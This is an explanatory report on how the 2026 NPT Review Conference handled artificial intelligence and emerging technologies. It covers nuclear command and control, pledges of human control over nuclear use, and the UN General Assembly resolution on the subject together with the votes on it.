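# How the 2026 NPT Review Conference handled AI and emerging technologies

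## The treaty, its review conferences and AI in nuclear command

The parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) held their Eleventh Review Conference in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. On the opening day, António Guterres, the head of the United Nations, asked in his *Secretary-General's remarks to the Eleventh Review Conference* that the treaty address new technologies, naming artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing, and that humanity never cede control over the use of nuclear weapons. The conference president's early drafts of an outcome document included a call for human control, but his last two only briefly mentioned discussions on emerging technologies. The conference closed without adopting either of those two, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

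### The bargain

The NPT has been in force since 1970 and has 191 states parties, nearly all the world's countries. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon State as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States meet that definition, and all other parties join as non-nuclear-weapon States. In Article I, the five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. In Article II, the rest promise not to receive or build them. Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon States to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear material is not diverted to weapons.

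In exchange, the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* recognises the non-nuclear states' right to peaceful nuclear energy (Article IV) and commits every party "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament (Article VI). Diplomats call disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses the treaty's three pillars.

Article VI has no deadline, and the lawyer Mika Hayashi points out in *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Nuclear Disarmament* (2020) that the treaty does not specify which measures the parties should negotiate. Much of the disagreement at review conferences stems from that gap. By 2026 the non-nuclear states had a new reason to complain, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February with no successor (Lennon, *Rising nuclear risks put global security pact to the test*, UN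 News).

The 1968 treaty does not mention computers. Articles I and II deal with control over nuclear weapons, but they were written to stop one state from passing that control to another. Adding a rule about machines by amendment would be nearly impossible. Article VIII requires a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon States and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. So when Guterres said that the treaty should evolve, the realistic place to begin was the text of a review conference.

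Four of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty, so nothing a review conference adopts binds them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined but later announced its withdrawal.

### How a review conference works

Article VIII provided for one review meeting, five years after the treaty took effect, and let a majority of the parties ask for more. The parties have met roughly every five years since, and a 1995 decision made this the regular schedule, with preparatory sessions in the years before each conference. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, describes how the four-week conference runs. Governments first state their positions in a general debate, and delegates then divide the work among three Main Committees. The first handles disarmament and security assurances, which are promises not to use nuclear weapons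 against states that have none. The second handles non-proliferation, safeguards and regional questions, and the third handles peaceful uses of nuclear energy. States and groups of states also submit working papers to put their views and proposed wording on record.

Committee chairs write draft reports during their committees' discussions, and the conference president combines them into a single document. In 2026 the president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, circulated a zero draft and then four revisions. The wording on AI came under disarmament, alongside the oldest disputes over the treaty.

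The draft rules of procedure, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), allow the conference to vote on matters of substance, but the parties have always sought consensus on the final document. Rule 28 requires delegates to make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, the president defers the question for 48 hours and keeps trying, after which the conference may vote. A proposal then passes with two thirds of those present and voting, provided that these make up at least half plus one of the participating states. Under these rules, a large majority could have adopted the human control paragraph over the objections of a few states. Because the parties seek consensus instead, the last draft keeps only what the most reluctant government will accept, an effect MP-IDSA describes as a veto for each state.

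The treaty does not require a review conference to produce a final document. Hartwell and Spilman (2026), in *The False Binary*, a brief for the British American Security Information Council, note that Article VIII does not say what a conference should produce, and that the parties have agreed on a final document by consensus only four times, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. (MP-IDSA also counts 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely and adopted a package of decisions but could not agree on a review of how the treaty was working.) Delegates have changed the format before to save part of a text. In 1985 they moved the most divisive issues into a separate paper, and in 2010 they agreed on an action plan but left the review of past performance as the president's own account.

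Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of an adopted final document on the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must take account of any "subsequent agreement" among the parties on what a treaty means. If a final document counts as one, its disarmament steps become a standard for judging whether a state is complying with Article VI. The Marshall Islands argued along these lines when it took the United Kingdom to the International Court of Justice, and several scholars agree. Hayashi finds the claim hard to sustain. A subsequent agreement must come from all the parties, but some don't attend the conferences or take part in adopting documents. The parties must also agree on what the text means. Delegates can accept a text by consensus while reading it in opposite ways, and Hayashi thinks nuclear and non-nuclear states have done this on disarmament. A sentence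 on human control would have to meet the same two conditions to count as a subsequent agreement.

The political weight of a review conference's agreements is visible but hard to measure. The 2000 conference agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament. At the 2005 conference, the American delegation would not treat them as a baseline, and the conference produced only a technical report. Yet Hartwell and Spilman observe that governments still argue over the 13 steps and measure progress against them. They also cite critics who see little correlation between what the parties agree and what happens afterwards. Both observations can be true, since other states can quote an adopted sentence at a government that may still ignore it.

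Neither of the two conferences before 2026 produced such a sentence. MP-IDSA attributes the 2015 conference's failure to a dispute over a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 conference's failure to Russia's objection to wording related to its war in Ukraine. The official record of 2022, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, shows that delegates adopted only the procedural part of their report, on the organization of their work, and scheduled the next conference for 2026.

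### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors, computers and communication links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit the orders. Most of the detail is secret, and the systems differ with each state's forces and doctrine (European Leadership Network, *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making*, 2025). The American system is the best documented. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how it would operate in a surprise missile attack, the case for which the United States built it.

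Planning for a nuclear strike begins years before any alarm. The president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. The defense secretary and the military turn that guidance into plans, select targets and match weapons to them, and lawyers check the results against the law of armed conflict. The resulting strike options go into a book that stays near the president at all times. Planners revise it constantly. If Russia dismantles some missile silos, for example, they take those silos off the target list. Planners could use AI to search imagery and other intelligence for targets that are new or have moved. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists targeting as one of three main areas of discussion, along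 with strategic warning and decision support.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a ballistic missile's engines almost immediately after launch. Ground stations process the data and send it to US Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces, to the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado Springs, and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California or Massachusetts may pick up the missile about ten minutes after launch, depending on where it came from. Machine-learning software could search the satellite and radar data faster than people can and flag a launch or unusual activity earlier.

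*Assessment.* Warning crews then judge whether the attack is real and report how confident they are. They compare sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that one fault is less likely to fool both. An AI system could combine these sources and estimate the probability that the attack is real. This could give the leader a few more minutes, but the system could also report a wrong result with high confidence. Su and colleagues cite the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system, which falsely reported an American missile attack in 1983.

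If the threat looks serious, officers bring increasingly senior people into an emergency conference until the president joins. The head of Strategic Command would probably brief the strike options. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear use, the Pentagon center convenes a separate, more formal decision conference. AI could support the decision by condensing the intelligence or recommending a course of action. If it ranks the options, the leader is already seeing a machine's judgement.

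*Decision.* In the United States, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons, and needs nobody's agreement. The Congressional Research Service puts the flight time of a long-range missile from Russia at around 30 minutes, and about half that for one fired from a submarine near the American coast. After subtracting time for detection, conferences and transmission, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Governments usually have this decision in mind when they promise human control. SIPRI (2025) found that just over half of the nuclear-armed states had explicitly made such a promise. Su and colleagues warn that the person who decides may come to accept a machine's suggestions uncritically (automation bias), and so exercise less judgement while still holding the authority to decide.

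To order a launch, the president proves his identity with codes from a card he carries. The Pentagon center then sends Emergency Action Messages, the coded launch orders, to missile launch centers, submarines and other commands. AI could help keep messages moving through damaged networks or spot a false one, but it could also help an enemy forge one. Congress seems to have had this stage in mind when it included a policy statement in the defense act for fiscal year 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the statement says that AI should not compromise "the validation of communication from command authorities" or the principle that carrying out a presidential order requires positive human action.

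Crews in missile launch centers, submarines and bombers carry out the launch order. An aircraft can launch the land-based missiles if an attack has disabled the ground centers. At this stage, AI's role is in guidance and navigation. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) lists delivery systems among the areas where AI has potential uses.

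Automation is certainly already part of nuclear operations. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), automation and AI have been used there for decades, if older kinds of software count. The firmest public claims about newer AI concern systems that feed nuclear command indirectly. Manpreet Sethi (2026), writing for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, reports that AI is already present in intelligence gathering, data processing and target identification. Public evidence of machine learning inside the warning and decision systems consists mostly of stated intentions. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. Su and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that many nuclear-armed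 states had explored AI for early warning, but they had not found it directly associated with efforts by China and India to build warning systems that would let them launch before incoming missiles land. Given the secrecy around these efforts, this is only weak evidence that AI is not involved.

AI has come first to intelligence and targeting, several steps before the decision to use nuclear weapons. This matters for the diplomacy because the public promises are about the decision itself. A government could fully keep such a promise and still let software shape nearly everything its leader knows when making that decision.

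### Entanglement and interference

The 2026 zero draft also dealt with two dangers that exist without AI but that AI may make worse. One is entanglement, the mixing of conventional and nuclear forces, or of their support systems, so that an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. In its primer, the Congressional Research Service gives the example of AEHF, a group of hardened American satellites that carries communications for both nuclear and conventional forces. An enemy might attack those satellites only to hamper American troops in a regional war, and Washington might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. Pentagon officials have told Congress that they would regard an attack on nuclear command assets as highly escalatory. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study of warning technology and crisis decisions, attributes the sharing of systems between nuclear and conventional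 forces to convenience, lower costs and flexibility.

Missiles can be entangled too, when the same type might carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead or when a conventional target lies close to a nuclear one. Su and colleagues describe how India, during its fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, fired BrahMos cruise missiles that used AI for guidance and target recognition. One strike hit an air base in Rawalpindi near Pakistan's nuclear command centers. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. That is too little time for any leader to deliberate, and Su and colleagues think it gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI in its own response. This is probably the clearest recent example of the problem that Guterres raised, and it involves two states that the NPT does not bind.

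The other danger is interference, which covers attempts to jam, hack, blind or deceive the links and computers of nuclear command. American intelligence agencies describe Russian and Chinese systems that could disrupt or destroy satellites, and Congress requires a yearly review of how well nuclear command would withstand a cyberattack. An intruder could also skew the output of an AI warning system by corrupting its training data, and the operators might not notice, because the reasoning inside such systems is hard to inspect. Sethi, in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, adds that AI might help to break the encryption on command links or to fabricate a nuclear threat that sets off a real response. She recommends keeping an air gap, a complete physical separation, between early warning systems and launch commands.

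### Quantum technologies

Guterres named quantum computing alongside AI mainly because of encryption. A quantum computer uses the physics of very small systems to do certain calculations, such as factoring very large numbers, that would take an ordinary computer impossibly long. Much of today's public-key encryption is safe only because factoring is so slow, so a big enough quantum computer could let a state read an enemy's secret messages, and perhaps forge them. The machines built by 2025 were far too small and error-prone for that, and the American standards agency NIST published replacement methods in 2024. Since governments do not disclose how they encrypt launch orders, outsiders cannot tell how exposed those orders would be. The same physics can also protect communications through quantum key distribution, in which two stations exchange secret keys in a way that exposes an eavesdropper.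 Chinese scientists did this by satellite in 2017.

Quantum sensing is a separate field that uses instruments to register minute changes in magnetic fields or gravity. These instruments exist, but a network of them that could find a submerged submarine across a wide stretch of ocean is a projection, and forecasts usually combine it with AI to pick the signal out of the noise. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which warns that AI, quantum computing, advanced sensing and autonomous craft could together threaten the US missile submarine fleet. The report argues for road-mobile missiles as a backup, so its author had a reason to stress the danger. Even doubt about the submarines would matter, because a president who trusts that they will survive a first strike can wait for better information before he answers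 a warning. If he loses that trust, he again has only the ten minutes to decide.

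## Promises and votes on human control before the conference

When delegates met in New York in April 2026, all the nuclear-weapon States except Russia had publicly promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The narrowest of the four promises covered only the decision to use a weapon, while the broadest also covered the warnings that lead up to that decision and the orders that follow it. Three of the four States had nevertheless voted against the first UN General Assembly resolution on the subject five months before the conference.

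### The three-power pledge of 2022

In January 2022 the leaders of the five nuclear-weapon States jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also said that each intended to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorized or unintended use of nuclear weapons, but they did not mention AI. That June the British defence ministry promised to maintain human political control of Britain's nuclear weapons however it used AI in its strategic systems.

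France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a joint promise a few weeks later in *Principles and Responsible Practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper for the Tenth Review Conference. They committed to keeping "human control and involvement" in every action critical to "informing and executing" their decisions on the use of nuclear weapons, and described this as long-standing policy.

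The pledge covers much more than the decision itself. "Informing" includes the warning assessment and the briefing on strike options, and "executing" includes the transmission of the order and the launch. But each of the three governments decides for itself which actions are "critical", and "involvement" could mean as little as an officer glancing at a computer's output before passing it on. The governments also offered no way for others to check whether they are keeping the pledge.

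Neither China nor Russia signed the paper, and the conference ended that August without a substantive document, so the pledge remained a commitment by only three governments. The United States made it national policy in October 2022, when it promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

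American diplomats then tried to extend the promise to other countries. In February 2023 the United States published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and the first version applied the three-power sentence to all states. The United States removed the sentence before reissuing the declaration in November with other governments' support. In September 2024, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, about 60 governments, including the United States, endorsed the *Blueprint for Action*, which included a similar line. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document. So by late 2024 dozens of non-nuclear states had accepted the broad wording, but Russia and China had not.

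### The preparatory meetings of 2023 and 2024

AI was a minor subject at the first preparatory sessions for the 2026 conference. The 2023 session in Vienna ended without an official summary of the debate because Iran and others objected to the one the chair had written.

The chair of the 2024 session in Geneva published the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Chair's summary* (2024) with a warning that it was neither agreed language nor a consensus. In such summaries, "States parties" roughly indicates a view that nobody disputed, "many States parties" a widespread one, and "some States parties" one held by a smaller group. The views on AI were in the last category. Some parties wanted the nuclear-weapon States to do more to reduce risk, including measures against the potential of emerging technology "such as artificial intelligence and offensive cybercapabilities" to multiply nuclear risks. Some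 also cited the unknown impact of "new and disruptive technologies" as a reason to reconsider nuclear deterrence.

Neither passage included a call for human control. The chair recorded a general concern about technology and a request that the nuclear-weapon States work on it among themselves. A call for those States to make a specific commitment first appeared in the preparatory texts in 2025, after the American and Chinese presidents had agreed on a statement on human control.

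### What Biden and Xi agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Pacific economies. Both governments said afterwards that the two leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They had also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly.

This was the first time China had made such a commitment at that level, but it was much narrower than the three-power pledge because it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose an AI system compares satellite and radar data, concludes with 97 per cent probability that an attack is under way, and recommends a response, which the president has eight minutes to accept or reject. Either country would still be keeping the Lima promise, since a person decides. Under the three-power pledge, people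 would also have to be involved in producing the assessment, at least if the government regarded that step as critical.

The leaders did not define human control, announce further talks on the commitment or provide any way to check compliance. They signed no agreement, and Biden had only two months left in office. The commitment was valuable mostly because China, which had stayed out of the 2022 pledge, made it jointly with the United States, so other governments could now quote both countries.

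The broader US promise still stood after the Lima sentence. A White House framework of October 2024 had already barred government agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decision. Congress followed in December with a policy statement in the defense act.

### The chair's recommendations of 2025

Harold Agyeman of Ghana chaired the last preparatory session, held in New York from 28 April to 9 May 2025. His draft recommendations for the review conference included a paragraph on emerging technologies. In the French version, the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Recommandations formulées par la présidence de la troisième session du Comité préparatoire* (2025), he proposed that the parties note the need for more awareness of the opportunities and risks of these technologies and encourage debate on how they could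 help disarmament. He also proposed that the nuclear-weapon States reaffirm their commitment to human control over decisions related to the use of nuclear weapons and their delivery systems. All these steps were to take account of the need for an instrument of international law to govern emerging technologies.

The word "reaffirm" implied that all five had already made the commitment, but at most four had. "Decisions related to the use" is slightly broader than the Lima sentence, because it could cover decisions before and after the order itself, such as raising the alert level of forces. The last element went furthest, because no nuclear-weapon State had promised to work on a treaty or other legal instrument about AI in nuclear forces.

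The parties did not agree on the recommendations, and Agyeman sent them to the review conference on his own authority, as a working paper. There is little sign that the AI paragraph was among the obstacles. Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball (2025) report in *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* that delegates were close to agreeing on a separate package of reforms to the review process when disputes broke out on the final day among some of the nuclear-weapon States, including China. That impasse ended further work on the recommendations. Kuramitsu and colleagues name no state that objected to the paragraph on human control. The nuclear-weapon States may have disliked it, but the session collapsed before they had to accept or refuse it.

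A month later, in a report on military AI, Guterres made a simpler request, urging every state with nuclear weapons to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). This would in effect extend the Lima sentence from two states to nine.

### The General Assembly resolution

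Mexico took the issue to the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote and no state has a veto. It began consultations in July 2025 and submitted a draft on 16 October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. The Assembly's record of the draft lists Bolivia and Brazil among the states that joined later. All six original sponsors belong to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which every nuclear-armed state rejects.

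The Mexican delegate introduced the text on 30 October in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-made transcript, he presented it as modest, saying it would cost nothing and set up no new mechanism or process. Mexico had already made concessions. Egypt voted for the draft but regretted that the sponsors had given up "a considerable portion" of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon States had still rejected it (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025).

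The final text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It has four operative paragraphs, the ones in which the Assembly asks for or decides something.

1. The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated.
2. It urged nuclear-weapon States that had not yet done so to publish policies and doctrines affirming this and putting it into practice. The policies should also establish that such systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. States should voluntarily inform "relevant forums" about their measures, without prejudice to national security.
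3. It stressed the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and named meetings of the parties to relevant treaties among the places to develop them. The NPT review conference was the obvious next one.
4. It put the subject on the agenda of its next session, in autumn 2026.

"Demands" is the strongest verb the Assembly has, but its resolutions on disarmament do not bind anyone.

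In the preamble, the Assembly took note of the existing pledges and urged other states to make similar ones. It attributed the Lima sentence to China and the United States and the broader formula to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States had signed both. The preamble includes no Russian pledge.

### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it in the Assembly, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

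Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the text. China, which had abstained in the committee, was not among the opponents in December, nor were India and Pakistan. Three of the four nuclear-weapon States that voted no had promised human control. The United States voted the same way as Russia and North Korea, but not China, its partner in the Lima statement.

The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia asked for votes, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Delegates voted separately on two paragraphs. The Assembly kept a preambular paragraph on the technical weaknesses of AI, such as malfunction, intrusion, bias and hallucination (confident but false output), by 104 votes to 7 with 47 abstentions. It kept the decision to return to the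 subject in 2026 by 104 to 8 with 44 abstentions. There was no separate vote on the demand for human control, so the totals don't show how many states opposed it.

### The reasons they gave

In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered also on behalf of the United Kingdom and the United States, the three states gave one reason for not supporting the text: it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They then repeated the 2022 pledge nearly word for word.

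Taken literally, the complaint is only partly fair, because the Assembly did acknowledge benefits and called for research into how AI could help verify disarmament and make it more transparent. But the text does not mention that AI might make nuclear command safer, for example by catching a false alarm. Some governments without nuclear weapons saw the same gap. Japan, which depends on American nuclear protection, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour, but its delegate thought the sponsors could have better highlighted how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. He also objected that the paragraph on technical weaknesses mixed general computer risks with those specific to AI, and that it might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

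China's explanation, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025), revealed more about the nuclear-weapon States' position. Its delegate found "commendable elements" in the draft and restated China's commitment to keeping its nuclear weapons safe, reliable and controllable, but complained that certain paragraphs overemphasized the risks of military AI and touched on sensitive matters such as nuclear command, control and communications. He said the sponsors had not adequately addressed the legitimate concerns of all parties, "particularly nuclear weapon states". China also abstained on the two paragraphs that went to separate votes.

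### How a state could promise human control and vote no

The four texts use similar words for quite different undertakings.

| Date | Source | What people must control | What else it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France, UK and US | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Nothing |
| November 2024 | China and US | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing on nuclear weapons |
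| May 2025 | Chair's recommendations, not agreed | Decisions related to the use of nuclear weapons and their delivery systems | Taking account of the need for an international legal instrument |
| December 2025 | General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Published policies, common understandings and a new debate in 2026 |

The earlier pledges covered human control over decisions or actions, but the Assembly asked for control over systems. That is a large step because a command system contains thousands of automatic functions, such as filtering sensor noise and routing messages around a damaged link, that nobody supervises individually. A government that accepted the Assembly's wording could be asked about each one. It could answer that general oversight of the system is enough, but the sponsors did not define "control" or "oversight". The Swiss delegate also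 noted that the text does not address what is specific to human control in the nuclear field.

This explains China's abstention well, since Beijing had promised only to keep the decision under human control and its delegate openly objected to discussing command systems. It explains the three Western powers' abstentions less well, because their own pledge already covers warning and execution, and they did not complain about scope.

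The second paragraph of the resolution probably mattered more to the three governments. The 2022 pledge lets each government interpret its own promise, in secret if it chooses. The Assembly wanted states to publish their doctrines and tell other states how those doctrines work in practice, and it wanted a debate the following year at which anyone could ask for more. A state that is confident of keeping its promise may still refuse to explain its warning and launch procedures, because an adversary could use the explanation to look for weak points. The sponsors anticipated this concern and made the reports voluntary, with an exception for national security, but the three governments still voted no. They did not cite secrecy as a reason, so this explanation is an inference from what the text would have added to their existing commitments.

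The sponsors' other aims may also have influenced the three governments' votes. The resolution covers human control, but it begins by describing the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use, and the three governments regularly oppose disarmament resolutions from the same group of states. When they explained this vote, they also rejected references to the prohibition treaty in four other drafts. The AI resolution does not mention that treaty, but a yes vote would have helped the treaty's supporters set the agenda.

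France and Britain objected to the nuclear text but supported other UN work on military AI. According to Bruun and colleagues, they co-sponsored a broader resolution on AI in the military domain, which the Assembly adopted the same day by 167 votes to 5. The United States voted against both texts and a third on autonomous weapons, so its objection extended to the UN's role.

The no votes did not cancel the pledges, which the three governments renewed in the same statement. But the votes gave the non-nuclear states a reason to distrust the pledges, because the governments that made them would not accept the same promise in anyone else's wording. The votes also suggested that the review conference might be able to agree on a sentence close to the existing pledges, without reporting duties or a reference to whole systems. Such a sentence would require little of France, Britain, the United States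 and China beyond what they had already said. The president's first draft in 2026 followed that approach and welcomed the pledges.

### National positions by March 2026

American policy on international rules for AI had changed sharply since Lima, but the promise on nuclear weapons had not. In 2024 the Biden administration voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the Trump administration voted against its successor a year later, on the grounds that it could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology. Klare connects this vote with President Trump's talk of a race for global dominance in AI. Although the administration would not let an international body set the terms, it was still willing to describe its own practice, and in October 2025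 it joined the French statement reaffirming the broad 2022 formula.

In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to join a declaration on military AI at a summit that followed the one in Seoul. Only about a third of the countries attending agreed to it, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Delegates said that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitate to sign joint texts. The declaration was about military AI in general, so neither country broke its nuclear promise by declining. Still, the declaration's reception made it seem less likely that the two would sign something new on AI in New York.

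France and the United Kingdom held to the wording of 2022. China held to the Lima sentence and to its general language about control.

Russia's position is the least clear. Its nuclear doctrine, which President Putin revised in November 2024, leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. Following that rule gives the government some reason to keep machines out of the decision, but Moscow did not turn it into a pledge about AI. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. According to published accounts, a small crew of officers would have to act before any launch, but Russia has disclosed too little to show how the system works today.

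In the talks on autonomous weapons, Russian diplomats have long argued that existing international law is sufficient. Consistent with that view, Russia voted in December 2025 against the resolutions on nuclear command, military AI and autonomous weapons. This record does not show that Russia would let a machine decide on nuclear use, but Russia had so far avoided the public promise of human control that the other four nuclear-weapon States had made. A text calling on all five to "reaffirm" human control would therefore mean a new commitment for Russia.

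## Guterres's call and what states asked for in statements and working papers

At the review conference, which opened on 27 April 2026, groups of states without nuclear weapons called for human control. Together, these groups include well over half of the treaty's parties. The nuclear-weapon States could easily have repeated their earlier promises of human control, but a long summary of the opening debate attributes no statement on AI to any of the five. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) published the summary through its disarmament programme, Reaching Critical Will.

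### What Guterres asked for

On the first morning, Guterres asked governments to keep the promises they had already made under the treaty, without conditions, delays or excuses. He also asked delegates to lay the groundwork for the treaty to evolve, naming AI and quantum computing as new dangers that make the nuclear threat worse. He said the treaty must "grapple with the nexus" between nuclear weapons and new technologies and ensure that, as long as nuclear weapons exist, "humanity never cedes control over their use."

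Guterres's call covers only the use of nuclear weapons, like the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima. He did not ask anyone to publish a doctrine or to report on how they kept control, though the General Assembly had requested both in December.

A year earlier Guterres had made a similar request to every state with nuclear weapons. In New York he was addressing the parties to a treaty that covers only five of those nine states and has no body that could inspect a launch system or rule on what counts as control. In practice he was asking the parties to put something in writing, and he let them choose between a declaration, a reporting duty, a plan for further talks or a legal rule.

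The conference president, Do Hung Viet, would have to draft it. Lennon's *As warheads proliferate, decades old nuclear weapons treaty must evolve* quotes him from the opening day on the looming arms race and the weakening taboo against nuclear weapons, but not on technology. His country, Vietnam, raised emerging technologies in the debate.

### Nakamitsu's doubts about the forum

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, had sounded less hopeful. On 24 April, three days before the conference opened, a reporter asked her whether it would discuss AI in nuclear forces. According to IPS's *‘Significant Stress’ as UN Prepares for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Conference* (2026), she answered that the subject was "beginning to be discussed on different platforms" and that there would be further consultations in Geneva during the year. IPS paraphrases her as adding that the NPT conference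 might not be the forum for taking it further. The UN's published extracts from the briefing omit the exchange, so her actual words may have been more or less definite. IPS does quote her as saying that humans "obviously" have to retain oversight of nuclear command and control.

Nakamitsu's prediction of what states would do did not contradict Guterres's call for what they ought to do. She expected little from the conference in general. In UNifeed's set of extracts, *UN / NON-PROLIFERATION NUCLEAR WEAPONS* (2026), she doubts that states will offer detailed disarmament commitments and puts her hope in a shared feeling that the treaty needs protecting. Her office also saw AI as relevant to the NPT. Before the conference, it worked with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) on a series of events, including *The nuclear–AI nexus*, a 10 February briefing on what AI means for each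 of the treaty's three pillars.

There is a reasonable case for dealing with AI elsewhere. Another forum could include the four nuclear-armed states that the NPT does not bind, and an unrelated dispute can block a review conference's entire final document, including any text on AI. But all five nuclear-weapon States attend the conference, and Article VI obliges them to negotiate on disarmament. The alternatives were hardly more promising, given the American votes in the General Assembly and the refusal of the United States and China to join February's declaration on military AI. A government that wants no new commitment can also argue in each forum that the subject belongs in another.

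Hassan Elbahtimy's *10 Issues to Watch in the 2026 Review Conference* included emerging technologies. He thought they were proving hard to fit into the NPT's traditional agenda and that arguments from other UN bodies might carry over to the conference in New York.

### Who raised AI in the general debate

The arguments about AI did carry over into the conference, but they were never its main business. The conference began with a dispute over Iran's appointment as a vice-president, which the United States called an affront to the treaty. Lennon reports that Viet avoided a vote by letting the objectors formally dissociate themselves from the decision. Al-Monitor (2026) suggested that AI could be a prominent issue, but the possible deal-breakers it listed were the wars in Ukraine and Iran, the Iranian nuclear program, fears of proliferation and North Korea's arsenal. The general debate was still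 going on 29 April, the third day. The short summaries that introduce the UN's four press reports on the debate, collected in the United Nations' *11th NPT Review Conference*, do not mention AI.

WILPF's summary is more useful here because it is arranged by subject. It names 19 states that expressed concern about the risks of emerging technologies:

- in Southeast Asia, Indonesia, Myanmar, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Viet Nam;
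- in Africa, Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Mozambique, Nigeria and Zambia;
- in Latin America and the Caribbean, Cuba, El Salvador, Guyana and Mexico;
- in Europe, Malta, Portugal and San Marino;
- elsewhere in Asia, Kazakhstan and Sri Lanka.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries, and the African Group did the same. Four of the 19 (El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Malta and Mexico) were original sponsors of the General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command. Most of the 19 belong to the treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons. Portugal is the only NATO member on the list.

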